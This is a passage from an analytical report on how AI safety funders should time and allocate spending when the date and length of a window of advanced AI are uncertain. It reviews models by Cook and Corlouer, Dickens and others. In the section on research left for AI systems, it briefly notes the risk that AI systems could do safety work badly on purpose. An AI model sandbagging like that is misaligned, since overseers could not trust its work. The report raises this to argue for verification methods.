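An organisation that knew the window's length would never choose this mix, because it would put everything into fixed preparation for a 6-month window and keep everything flexible for a 24-month one. Harrison and Van Mieghem (1999) found something similar in manufacturing, where the best investment under uncertain demand typically leaves resources unbalanced in a way that could never be best if the firm knew demand. A sensible mix will therefore look mistaken afterwards, whether the window turns out to be short or long. A planner who mainly wanted to limit regret would choose somewhat more fixed preparation.

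The best share for fixed preparation depends heavily on the chance of a short window. Fixed preparation should get nothing if that chance is below about 43%, about 87 units at 60%, and the whole budget from 62.5%. At even odds, however, the best mix is less than 1% better than keeping everything flexible, so the exact split isn't worth a long argument. Knowing the window's length before dividing the budget would help far more, raising the average benefit to 12.07.

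### Paying for readiness

Suppose the organisation puts 10 units into readiness spending and keeps the other 90 flexible. The readiness spending doubles the yield of flexible capacity in a short window, from 0.4 to 0.8, and leaves the long-window yield at 2. The organisation then gets 72 units of work in the short window and 180 in the long one. The average benefit is 10.95, which is higher than any mix of fixed and flexible spending gives without readiness spending. The best of those mixes would need a budget of about 112 units to match it.

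Readiness spending is like the price of an option: the organisation spends 10 units now so that it can act quickly later. Compared with keeping all 100 units flexible, it loses 20 units of work if the window is long and gains 32 if it is short. It could spend almost 20 units on the same improvement before the one-third mix became better. At 10 units, the spending is worthwhile if it raises the short-window yield to at least about 0.58.

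Eliminating the six-week redirection delay would raise the yield to only about 0.53 in the short window, not 0.8, and to 2.13 in the long one. After spending 10 on this, the organisation would have an average benefit of 10.39, barely more than the 10.33 it could get without readiness spending. To reach 0.8, the capacity must also work better in its early months, for example because staff already know which tasks to give AI systems and how to check the results.

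Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, roughly estimates that, on what he calls a quite optimistic view, AI might triple the pace of research in one year and multiply it by ten in another. Those two years would contain 13 years' worth of work, a gain of 11. But he thinks safety work might lose half of that gain, partly because it takes time to bring AI into real projects, which would leave about six extra years. On those figures, readiness spending that prevented a tenth of the loss would save about half a year of research.

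### What the units stand for

Assets differ in how much they can achieve in six months. The table classes money, computing power and staff as flexible capacity, security as mostly fixed preparation, and research tools as a form of readiness spending.

| Asset | What limits it in a short window | How to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Slow approval, or nothing useful to buy | Agree approval rules and draft contracts |
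| Computing power | No access to the newest models | Negotiate access and test the software |
| Generalist staff | Time needed to learn new tasks | Train people across teams and hold exercises |
| Security against model theft | Construction and installation time | Build it before the window |
| Research tools for AI labour | Poor fit with new systems | Build adaptable tools and keep testing them |

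An organisation can estimate yields separately for each asset. If the two windows are equally likely, and ignoring diminishing returns, it should prepare an asset in advance when the yields from waiting average less than 1 across the two windows. The secure facility from the first section takes eighteen months to build, so starting it when the window opens would yield nothing in a 6-month window and little in a 24-month one. If building it early costs about the same as building it later, and it will suit the eventual systems, it should be fixed preparation.

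At the other extreme, engineering-heavy research is often worth delaying. Suppose a team needs seven months to complete a large software project today. It could spend six months on ten smaller projects, then finish the large one in two months with help from AI agents. Waiting makes sense if the agents arrive on time, so the decision depends on when they arrive as well as on the length of the window.

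Research tools are harder to judge because people have to develop them on today's systems. Some safety researchers think experiments on current models are worth doing, even as poor substitutes for experiments on dangerous ones. The exact results may not carry over, but the software can, along with a rough idea of which technique to try first and who is good at what. If researchers' time is extremely scarce in the window, months of work now could be worthwhile even if they save only days later. Critics reply that people read too much into weak experiments, and that a team could enter the window confident in the wrong technique. A team should therefore probably value the tools and practice more than the findings.

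Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a 2025 essay by Joshua Clymer, recommends that a responsible AI developer devote most of its safety resources to preparation until AI meaningfully accelerates AI research. The priorities are making people aware of the risks, getting ready to obtain safety research from AI systems, and preparing extremely strong security.

In this report's terms, getting ready to use AI researchers is readiness spending, while much of the security work is fixed preparation with a long lead time. The essay therefore does not recommend keeping most resources in reserve. Its priorities fit the model's result that readiness can matter more than the split between fixed preparation and flexible capacity, but they support it only weakly, because the essay summarises one view and its recommendation is a judgement. The recommendation also concerns the date when AI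 begins to accelerate research, because the developer's priorities change then, however long the following period lasts.

### Leaving research for AI systems to finish

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues against abandoning theoretical research that would take people decades, even if the window may open soon. Future AI systems could continue the unfinished work, and people can direct them better if they already understand the subject. Without these partly developed ideas, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study.

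He applies this especially to decision theory and agent foundations, the study of how goal-directed systems reason and act. Work on understanding or controlling current language models is more likely to be useful in the short term, so the case for it depends less on the argument.

Nesov says his argument holds even without a significant chance of a late window. But the window must be long enough for AI systems to complete the theory and turn it into usable techniques. In the 100-unit model, unfinished theory counts as readiness spending because it protects nobody by itself. If it helped only in the long window, 10 units of it would have to raise the flexible yield there from 2 to about 2.4 to match the best plan without readiness spending.

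Charbel-Raphaël, replying to the post, agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than none, but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. Researchers could spend the same hours on monitoring current systems or on governance. If that guess is right, theory deserves priority only when it would otherwise be more than ten times as valuable as those alternatives. Charbel-Raphaël also warned that a flawed theory could lead AI systems in the wrong direction, and that theorists have an obvious motive for believing their work will remain useful.

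Someone also has to ask the AI systems to do this research. Nikola Jurkovic, another commenter, pointed out that if the leaders of AI companies do not respect a line of research, their AI workers are unlikely to pursue it. Researchers should therefore concentrate on building credibility, which includes having a widely accepted account of how their work would help. They should also position themselves to supervise AI workers, because companies may want human experts for that.

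John Wentworth disagreed that the companies' leaders would matter much. He argued that as long as one leading company keeps selling access to its best models, outsiders can direct those models, and they mostly need the skill to do it well. Lucas Teixeira replied that once AI can automate research, companies will use more of their computing power on their own projects, leaving outside efforts uncompetitive. Wentworth doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back safety research at all. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop offering their best models to the public if those models became too useful to attackers. If progress accelerates, a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders using models as far behind the best ones as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

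If Wentworth is right, outside researchers need money and practice in using AI. If Teixeira or Ruthenis is right, they also need an agreement with a developer, which they would have to get before the window, while the developer still has computing power to spare.

The most widely applicable objection is that the AI systems could do the work badly on purpose, which also threatens Cotra's plan. Nesov's argument includes no way to detect this. One commenter concluded that a framework for verifying an approach should be a priority, so that people can safely hand it over. This seems right, because verification methods would be useful whichever theory proves correct, whereas a half-finished theory is useful only if it points in a good direction that AI systems would not have found alone. The case for continuing some theoretical research is fairly strong, but the case for prioritizing it depends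 on both of those conditions.

### How flexible capacity fails

The model assumes that an organisation can always use its flexible capacity, but hiring delays, for example, can prevent this. Suppose a new researcher takes four months to recruit and two to train. Money set aside for that person would produce no work in a 6-month window and 18 months of work in a 24-month one. For a short window, existing staff are therefore a more reliable source of flexible capacity than a recruitment budget.

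How people work together also affects how fast a team can grow. Fleischman contrasts clothing factories with car plants. In a clothing factory each worker operates a sewing machine, so the firm can add people without reorganising production. On a car assembly line each worker has a specialised task that depends on the others, so plants usually change workers' hours rather than their number. A safety team whose members test models independently should be able to expand faster than one in which every result passes through the same two experts. AI labour might reduce the need to recruit, but those two experts would still have to review its output.

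Procedures can fail too, especially if nobody has tried them. Suppose 10 units of readiness spending will either double the short-window yield or achieve nothing. If the organisation won't find out which until the window opens, and keeps its other 90 units flexible, the spending needs about a 50% chance of success to be worthwhile. If the organisation can test the procedure before dividing the 90 units, a 46% chance is enough. The difference is small because the calculation leaves out the main benefit of a rehearsal, which is being able to fix whatever went wrong.

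The most damaging failure is a reserve that nobody has the authority to release. A foundation's board may not meet in time, or a company's safety team may find that only the chief executive can take computing power away from a profitable product. In the model, a 5% chance that flexible capacity stays locked for the whole window, whether short or long, raises the best amount of fixed preparation from 33 units to about 57, and a 10% chance raises it to about 77. If the chance is more than about 2.3%, keeping everything flexible does worse than fixing everything. These figures are so sensitive to that chance partly because the square root makes a window with no protective work extremely bad.

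An organisation can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who may release the reserve, who replaces that person if they are unavailable, and what evidence they need. It can also let them release the reserve in stages, so that a false alarm does not use it all up. In the model, eliminating a 10% chance of a locked reserve is worth just over 5 of the 100 units, and writing such rules should cost much less than that.

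## How fast to spend a safety budget when the date of advanced AI is uncertain

The organisation in the 100-unit model divided its budget once, before the window opened. A foundation with an endowment decides each year how much to spend, and it earns a return on the rest. Waiting therefore gives it more to spend later, but the window may open before it has done the work.

Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled this choice mathematically in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%. Their main results concern only the date AGI arrives, but the model can also include the length of the window through an optional "fire alarm" that gives the funder some warning.

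### Money, research and influence

In the model, a single funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk, and can save it or spend it on research or influence. Research includes safety knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is control over how AI is developed, and ranges from personal connections to laws.

Let M be the funder's money, R its stock of research and I its stock of influence. It spends x a year on research and y on influence. The stocks then change at these rates:

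- dM/dt = rM − x − y
- dR/dt = x^η₁ × R^α₁ + λ₁R
- dI/dt = c × y^η₂ × I^α₂ + λ₂I

Money grows at the rate of return, r, and shrinks as the funder spends it. Cook estimated r at 20% a year in 2022 and assumed it would fall towards 8.5%.

Research grows less than proportionally with spending. The exponent η₁ is 0.3, so doubling a year's spending adds only 23% to the research it produces. Spending $50 million in each of two years produces 62% more research than spending $100 million in one, which is a strong reason not to leave all the spending to the end. The exponent α₁ determines whether past research makes new research cheaper. Cook was unsure of its value and set it to zero. Research also loses about 3% of its value each year (λ₁ = −0.03), so its value halves in about 23 years.

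Influence has steeper diminishing returns (η₂ is 0.2), but it becomes cheaper as the funder acquires more of it (α₂ is 0.3). It also fades much faster. With λ₂ at −0.25, half is gone in 2.8 years, because the companies that listen to the funder may lose their lead. The factor c represents competition. By Cook's guess, a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and it will eventually buy 2% as much. (The published equation subtracts λ₂I. Since λ₂ is already negative, that would make influence grow by itself, so the sign here follows the stated meaning.)

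The two stocks combine into preparedness, S:

S = [γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here γ is the weight on research, which Cook set at 0.6, and ρ measures how well one stock can replace the other. If ρ is 1, plenty of research can make up for having no influence, but if ρ is very negative, the result depends almost entirely on the scarcer stock. Cook set ρ at 0.3 because he thought the problem was mainly technical but impossible to solve without influencing developers.

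If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

an S-shaped curve with steepness l and midpoint S₀. Its slope is l × Q × (1 − Q), so extra preparedness helps most when the chance of success is one half. At a 10% chance, the next unit helps 36% as much as it would at the midpoint, and at a 1% chance only 4% as much.

The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so it maximises the average

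U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−d·t) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t. The discount rate d, which Cook set at 2%, covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless. U is therefore a discounted probability of success. Money left over when AGI arrives counts for nothing.

Under the best spending schedule, the last dollar is worth the same whether the funder saves it, spends it on research or spends it on influence. No formula gives that schedule, so Cook and Corlouer searched for it numerically. They warn that the search does not always find it.

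### Spending rates by date and difficulty

The main results cover three median dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the best average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital. The figures in brackets are the gain in U over spending a constant 4%.

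| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (37.6%) | 30% (39.3%) | 35% (12.3%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18.4%) | 12% (14.9%) | 8% (5.85%) |
| 2050 | 15% (11.8%) | 10% (12.0%) | 5% (1.55%) |

The spending rates are approximate, and Cook and Corlouer give slightly different rates for the hard cases in different passages. They also put the gain in the medium case with a 2040 median at around 30%, twice the figure in their table.

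A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median date for advanced AI is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. This is because a funder with little chance of success gains little from each extra unit until it nears the steep part of the S-shaped curve. With decades to get there, it can let its money grow first, but with eight years it must spend heavily at once.

The model rarely supports saving by people who expect AGI soon. Some of them argue for it because they think nobody can do much in a few years and the money will matter more if AGI turns out to be late. The model supports saving in their case when the present chance of success is tiny but could rise steeply within a few decades, the discount rate is low, and influence either stays affordable or hardly matters.

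The best schedule is generally 5 to 15% better than spending only what the money earns. At a 20% return, spending only the returns already means spending 20% of capital a year, far more than any funder did in 2022. If the return falls smoothly, as Cook assumed, it averages about 14% up to 2030. In four of the nine cases, the best spending rate is below that average, so the endowment would keep growing. For anyone whose median date for advanced AI is 2040 or later, following the advice to spend more would mostly mean letting the money grow more slowly.

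The estimate of actual spending is also rough. Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, out of about $17.8 billion available for all causes. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of that money was meant for AI risk, which gives a spending rate of 2.6%. The rate would be higher if the true share was smaller.

### How well the advice survives other inputs

Cook later tested the result with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random many times and compares fixed plans across the draws. He varied nearly every input, including the return on investments, so the funder could lose money. The best plan with a constant spending rate spent 4 to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate spent about 8% a year until 2030 and about 6% afterwards.

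These rates still support spending faster than 3%, but they are far below 35%. A funder who is unsure of the inputs should therefore not rely on the highest rate in the table. Cook used few samples and assumed an even split between research and influence. He also allowed for a fire alarm, and thought the best rates would probably have been higher without one.

The paper's alternative model gives weaker support. It replaces money with a general stock of capacity, such as skills, trust and knowledge, which grows by 40% a year at first and by 20% later. The community can "crunch" by using up this capacity on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. If the median date for advanced AI is 2030, it should use up 5 to 10% of its capacity a year this way, but if the median is 2040 or 2050, it should use up at most about 3%.

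In every case, the heaviest crunching begins after the single most likely date of AGI. One reader wondered whether this odd result counted against the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is worthwhile as long as capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI falls. The result therefore depends on the assumed growth of 20 to 40%, which a community could hardly sustain for decades.

### What the fire alarm adds

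The fire alarm is a signal that AGI is a known time away. When it sounds, the funder can spend part of its remaining money on last-minute work. With six months' warning and 10% of the money spent, U is 36% higher than with no alarm. With a year's warning and 20% spent, it is 56% higher. Starting from the 0.317 that Cook and Corlouer report for their standard budget, U would rise to about 0.43 or 0.49, a larger gain than almost any in the table above.

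This is the closest the model comes to including a window. The arrival date p(t) becomes the date of the alarm, and the warning time T is the window's length. Cook estimated T by asking how far a less careful company would be behind a leading one that had built AGI and was holding it back. He guessed six months, with a 90% range from one month to two years. The funder learns the exact value of T when the alarm sounds, so the window's length is never uncertain when they spend. The model also assumes there are no false alarms.

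Suppose the funder spends a fraction f of its money at a constant rate z = fM/T during the warning. Cook expected money to achieve very little by then, because only a few researchers, perhaps all inside one company, would have the access to do useful work. He therefore lowered the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05. He also assumed that earlier research would make new research easier, and that nothing would go stale. Research then grows at the rate

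dR/dt = z^0.05 × R^0.3.

Dividing by R^0.3 and integrating over the warning gives

(R at the end)^0.7 = (R at the alarm)^0.7 + 0.7 × z^0.05 × T.

The last term is what the alarm adds. Since z is fM/T, this term is proportional to (fM)^0.05 × T^0.95. Raising the share spent from 1% to 50%, the whole of Cook's range, increases the term by only 22%, while lengthening the warning from one month to two years increases it about twentyfold.

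The two published cases both spend the funder's money at a rate of 20% per year, but for different lengths of time. With the same money, the longer warning adds exactly twice as much. If the funder had spent only 10% over the full year, the longer warning would still have added 1.93 times as much. The benefit therefore comes almost entirely from having more time to work after the alarm, and is little evidence for keeping a large reserve.

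Part of the benefit may also be an artefact. According to the model's instructions, a user who adds an alarm should enter the date of the alarm instead of the date of AGI. The published comparison appears to change only the alarm, not the date. If so, AGI also arrived six months or a year later in those runs, and some of the 36% and 56% comes from that delay.

### Why a warning raises early spending

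In the model, the best schedule for a funder who knows it will get a warning spends more before the warning, although one would expect the funder to save more for it. When Cook and Corlouer published the work on a forum, they could only speculate that the alarm acts like a larger starting budget, which also raises the best rate of spending. The equations suggest how this might happen.

While success is unlikely, early and late work make each other more valuable because the curve is S-shaped. If last-minute work will raise the chance of success from 10% to 20%, the slope of the curve rises from 0.09l to 0.16l, so each extra unit of preparedness from early spending becomes 78% more valuable. Above a 50% chance, the effect reverses because the curve flattens.

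Early research also makes the last-minute work more productive. Differentiating the formula above shows that an extra unit of research completed by the alarm becomes (R at the end / R at the alarm)^0.3 units by the end. If research doubles during the warning, the extra unit becomes 1.23 units. Early research therefore partly substitutes for readiness spending.

Meanwhile, saving brings little benefit. A funder that reaches the alarm with twice as much money gets only 3.5% more from the research term, and in the published cases it can spend only a tenth or a fifth of its money. The alarm makes preparation more valuable but adds little to the value of the reserve, so spending moves earlier.

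This explanation fits the equations, but nobody has published the runs that would confirm it, such as ones that change one exponent at a time. It also implies that saving would become attractive again if money could buy a great deal of useful work after the alarm. Cook made the same point in reply to a critic, saying that the rates in the main results are probably too high if there are many good ways to spend after an alarm.

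### A simpler model with lower rates

Michael Dickens had used a simpler model to ask a narrower question, whether earlier dates for AGI justify faster spending at all. In his model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. AGI arrives at an unknown date and is safe only if total research has passed an unknown threshold. If AGI is unsafe, everyone dies; otherwise, the funder gains utility equal to the logarithm of its remaining money.

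If the median date for AGI is around 2050, the best plan is to spend nothing until AGI is within a few decades, then about 3% a year. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years, then about 1% a year. If it is only ten years away, the funder should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1 to 2% after that. Earlier dates justify faster spending, but the fastest of these rates, 5%, only equals the lowest rate in Cook and Corlouer's table.

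Much of the difference comes from valuing the leftover money. In an earlier version of Dickens's model, the funder aimed only to minimise the chance of extinction, and spent far more each decade, sometimes everything. A reader objected that an altruist should prefer that version, since a slightly larger fortune after safe AGI matters little compared with the chance of getting there. Dickens replied that he didn't know which version was more realistic. He had changed the model because the result was stronger if earlier dates still mattered when money had other uses.

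Dickens also assumed that money turns into research instantly at any scale. Under that assumption, a funder loses nothing by waiting and then spending a huge sum at once, whereas in Cook and Corlouer's model diminishing returns mean that the same sum achieves much less. His advice applies only to money, since researchers cannot save this year's labour for later and so should weigh possible dates differently. His model deals only with the date of advanced AI, and its ten-year steps are too long to represent a one-year window.

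### Objections and replies

Philip Trammell, who has modelled when patient philanthropists should give, thought Cook and Corlouer's approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole safety budget. Someone who controls only part of it also has to consider how other funders will respond, which makes the decision a problem in game theory. Cook replied that people funding work on AI risk have similar enough goals to be treated as a single funder, and that their work probably doesn't change how much effort AI companies put into safety. Treating them as a single funder was a reasonable approximation in 2022, when by his estimate one foundation supplied two thirds of the money.

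Trammell also found errors that he considered large enough to make the numbers unreliable. In one, the effect of the fire alarm on the yield of late spending depends on whether spending is measured in millions or billions of dollars, which should make no difference. At $800 million a year, measuring in millions gives 800^0.3 = 7.4 and 800^0.05 = 1.4, so lowering the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 cuts the yield by about four fifths. Measuring in billions gives 0.8^0.3 = 0.94 and 0.8^0.05 = 0.99, so the same change raises the yield slightly.

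Cook accepted the point. He noted that the error does not affect the main results, which assume no spending after an alarm, and that with amounts in millions the exponent at least works in the intended direction. He planned to use the same exponent before and after the alarm, with a multiplier for the late period, but later said he had not computed the corrected results, so the 36% and 56% still come from the original formula.

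Another reader was tempted by the idea that funders could gain so much just by lowering their standard for grants, but suspected that lowering it that far would be a terrible idea, which would mean some part of the model is wrong. The reader suggested that very high spending might do harm, for instance by giving funders a reputation for waste, or that funders might run out of good projects. The equations allow for neither, because every extra dollar adds some research or influence. Cook and Corlouer concede that funders lack both people to vet grants and projects that can absorb large sums. The model also keeps returns to spending constant over time, whereas in practice a funder can improve them by starting organisations early and letting them grow.

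They regard the omission of outside research as the model's biggest weakness. The model counts only research the funder pays for, although universities and companies also do safety research, and the omission matters more the later AGI arrives. The model also assumes that spending doesn't affect when AGI arrives, so it leaves out the benefit of work that slows AI development. It needs around 40 inputs, and Cook admits to spending as little as five minutes on some of them.

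### The 2022 inputs in late 2026

For people who expect AGI soon, even the earliest row of the spending table is out of date, because it put a 50% chance on AGI by 2030, which was then eight years away. The AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, ran a version with a median of 2027 to estimate the value of more accurate timelines. People who accept the LEAP panel's median of 2050 expect a wait of 24 years, which falls between the 2040 and 2050 rows when those are counted from 2022.

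The opening rates from the first section show how far apart these positions are. Suppose saved money earns 20% a year but becomes useless if the window opens. At an opening rate of 0.61, a dollar saved for a year is worth 65 cents on average. At 0.029, it is worth $1.17. People facing the higher rate should save only if they can still use the money inside the window.

The available money has changed even more. Cook and Corlouer started from $4 billion for AI safety, based on a total of about $32 billion for all causes. More than half of that total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks. By the paper's figures, halving the starting money lowers U by 31%, and multiplying it by ten roughly doubles U.

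Since then, shares in AI companies have created a much larger pool. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion early in 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts them at $112 billion after the company's stock market listing in November. The Next Web reports an estimate that the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees are worth $370 billion.

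*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forecast of how much money will reach the field, starts from $311 billion in assets but estimates that only $6.84 billion a year will go strictly to safety. One year of that funding would still exceed the entire endowment in the 2022 model. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly donors can sell shares, how much they pay out and which causes they choose. The founders' pledges are also not legally binding.

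Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and in the forecast, the amount of spendable money jumps in 2028. If the window opened in mid-2027 and lasted a year, much of the new money would arrive as the window closed. Funders who already have cash should therefore spend it faster than they would if they were the only funders. Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher, made a similar argument about his own donations, saying that a dollar given now is worth more if a great deal of money will arrive next year.

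Cook and Corlouer assumed that money grows in proportion to what funders already have. They tried adding new donors and doubted that this would change the advice much, but they were not considering an inflow larger than the original endowment. The inflow also weakens the single-funder assumption, because a foundation, several founders and many employees will now decide separately. According to The Next Web, independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. A crash in those prices would cut everyone's budget at once, though it might also mean that AI was progressing more slowly.

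There is no reliable current figure for the share of safety money that funders spend. The best substitute is one large donor couple's giving across all causes. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 and had about $21 billion left, not counting some other funds. That is about 2.9%, almost the same as the 2022 estimate. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that their main grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. That would be 9.5% if it all came from the same $21 billion, but some comes from other donors. Spending has clearly accelerated, perhaps into the range the model gives for a median of 2040, but it is still far below the range for 2030.

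### What AI labour does to late spending

Of the 2022 inputs, the exponent of 0.05 is probably the least realistic now. It represents a last-minute period in which a few people do all the useful research and more money hardly helps. Cotra's plan assumes nearly the opposite, because a funder could buy enormous amounts of AI labour. Spending ten times as much raises yearly research output by 12% with an exponent of 0.05 and doubles it with the ordinary exponent of 0.3.

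Cook's proposed correction makes it possible to see what is at stake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a funder has 100 units and knows that the window will open in exactly a year. It spends e during that year and the rest during a window of T years, in which the same rate of spending produces k times as much research. Total research is

e^0.3 + k × T × ((100 − e)/T)^0.3.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the funder should spend k^(1/0.7) times as fast inside the window as before it. If AI triples productivity (k = 3), that is 4.8 times as fast. The table shows how much to spend before the window opens.

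| Length of the window | AI labour changes nothing (k = 1) | Doubles productivity (k = 2) | Triples productivity (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92 | 82 | 71 |
| 6 months | 67 | 43 | 29 |
| 12 months | 50 | 27 | 17 |
| 24 months | 33 | 16 | 9 |

With the date held fixed, the best amount of early spending ranges from 9 to 92 units, and the length of the window affects it as much as the productivity of AI labour does. The calculation leaves out investment returns, the S-shaped curve, and everything that makes early work useful later. The true figures for early spending should be higher because of this last factor, which also drove Cook and Corlouer's result in the other direction.

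Nobody has measured k for safety research. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at twice its historical rate concerns AI development as a whole, and Greenblatt's threefold speed-up was explicitly optimistic. A funder may also be unable to buy AI labour in time. If the chance that the funder can use the reserve is one half, the best early spending for a 12-month window with tripled productivity rises from 17 units to 36. If that chance is one third, the advantage of AI labour disappears and the best early spending returns to 50 units.

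## When committing now beats waiting for information

A yearly spending rate does not determine which projects to start. The earlier comparison between funding a monitoring technique and waiting for evidence assumed that work started today would be ready in time. But a project that takes years may finish too late even if it starts today.

### A rule for slow projects

Suppose a project costs c and takes L years. It yields a benefit of V if it is finished before the window opens and suits the AI systems of that time. The chance that it will suit them is q, and decisive evidence on that question will arrive in D years. (D here is not the window's length.) The window opens at a constant hazard rate h, and work unfinished by then yields no benefit.

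A funder who commits now pays c whatever happens. The chance that the window stays closed for L years is e^(−hL), so committing now is worth

qVe^(−hL) − c.

A funder who waits will start only if the window is still closed after D years and the evidence is favourable. Waiting is therefore worth

e^(−hD) × q(Ve^(−hL) − c),

or zero if that is negative.

In this example, a two-year project costs 1, has an even chance of being useful, and is worth 10 if it is. The evidence will arrive in a year. The last column of the table shows how soon the evidence would have to arrive for waiting to be better.

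| Opening rate per year | Commit now | Wait a year | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.029 | 3.72 | 4.10 | 4.4 years |
| 0.045 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 2.9 years |
| 0.1 | 3.09 | 3.25 | 1.5 years |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 0.8 years |
| 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.2 years |

The lowest rate comes from the LEAP panel. A rate of 0.045 corresponds to a 1 in 5 chance within five years, and the AI Futures Project's forecast implies a rate of at least 0.61.

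Waiting a year is better at rates below about 0.19, and committing now is better between 0.19 and 0.54. Above 0.54 waiting is better again, but only because the project has become a poor investment. At a rate of 0.61, for example, it has a 30% chance of being ready in time. Committing now loses money above 0.80, and above 1.15 the project isn't worth starting even for someone who knows it is useful. The funder should look for shorter work instead. At a rate of 0.61, a six-month project with the same cost and half the benefit is worth 0.84 if it starts at once, which is more than the two-year project is worth whether the funder commits now or waits.

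Committing wins only in the middle range because of what a year's delay actually costs. It moves the finish from the end of the second year to the end of the third, so the funder loses the benefit only if the window opens during the third year. Committing is better if

qV × (e^(−hL) − e^(−h(L+D))) > c × (1 − qe^(−hD)).

The bracket on the left is the chance that the window opens in that third year. This chance is small at low rates, because the window probably won't open so soon, and at high rates, because it has probably opened already. It peaks at about 15%, when the rate is about 0.41. The right-hand side is the spending a funder can expect to avoid by waiting. Someone who doesn't think the opening rate is constant can replace the bracket with their own probability that the window opens in the third year, and e^(−hD) with their own probability that it is still closed when the evidence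 arrives.

In this example, the choice matters little in the middle range, where committing is better by at most 0.09. The choice matters more when the work is more valuable. If success is worth 30 instead of 10, committing is better at every rate from about 0.04 to 1.26, which includes every rate in the table except the LEAP panel's.

### A longer window or weaker evidence

The rule treats the date as uncertain and assumes the window is so short that late work is useless. Now let the window last W years, no longer than the project takes, and let the benefit be proportional to the share of the window that the finished work covers. The effect is to multiply V in both expressions by

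(e^(hW) − 1) / (hW).

Committing beats waiting at rates between 0.16 and 0.90 if the window lasts 12 months, and between 0.14 and about 2.4 if it lasts 24 months. The window's length mainly affects the upper limit, because at low rates the work will probably be ready in time anyway. At the AI Futures Project's rate, a funder who expects almost no window should wait or find something quicker, but one who expects 12 months should start the two-year project now, which is worth 1.03, compared with 0.83 for waiting. An estimate of the window's length is therefore most useful to people who expect the window soonest.

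Evidence is rarely decisive. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, and the project costs 1 and is worth 10 if it proves useful. After unfavourable evidence, the project still has a 20% chance of being useful, so its expected value is 2, twice its cost. Unless the window is likely to open before the work is done, the funder would go ahead anyway, and waiting would only have lost time.

| Reliability of the evidence | Rates at which committing now is better |
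|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19 to 0.54 |
| 95% | 0.09 to 0.59 |
| 90% | Up to 0.63 |
| 80% | Up to 0.69 |

So when a project is cheap and its possible benefit is large, only very reliable evidence is worth waiting for. But in the first option example, where the project was more expensive, at a cost of 4, evidence that was 80% reliable affected the decision.

Overconfidence in the evidence is a separate risk. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* warns that firms may face substantial losses on real options if they ignore their uncertainty about a project's current value. A safety funder who treats an early test result as decisive would make the same mistake, and would be too willing to wait for that result.

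### The threshold when the opportunity can disappear

With r and δ both at 0.04 and volatility at 0.2, McDonald and Siegel's threshold was twice the project's cost. If the opportunity disappears at a rate of h per year, the investor adds h to the interest rate in the last term of the equation for β:

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − (r + h) = 0.

At h = 0.2, this becomes 0.02 × β(β − 1) = 0.24, so β rises from 2 to 4 and the threshold, β/(β − 1), falls from 2 to 1.33. A one-in-five yearly risk of losing the chance therefore removes two thirds of the extra margin that the option to wait adds to the threshold.

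This version assumes that the project pays as soon as the investor starts it. If the project takes two years and is worthless if it finishes late, its expected value at the start is Ve^(−2h), so V has to be e^(2h) times as large to reach the same threshold. The last column of the next table includes this correction but leaves out ordinary discounting over the two years.

| Rate at which the opportunity disappears | β | Required V/I if work finishes at once | Required V/I if it takes two years |
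|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.029 | 2.42 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 1.99 |
| 0.61 | 6.22 | 1.19 | 4.04 |

At a rate of 0.2, the two-year lead time almost exactly cancels the reduction. An early window justifies a lower bar for quick work and a higher bar for slow work. The table accounts only for the date. If the window were long enough for late work to be of some use, the values in the last column would be lower.

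### Projects that take time to build

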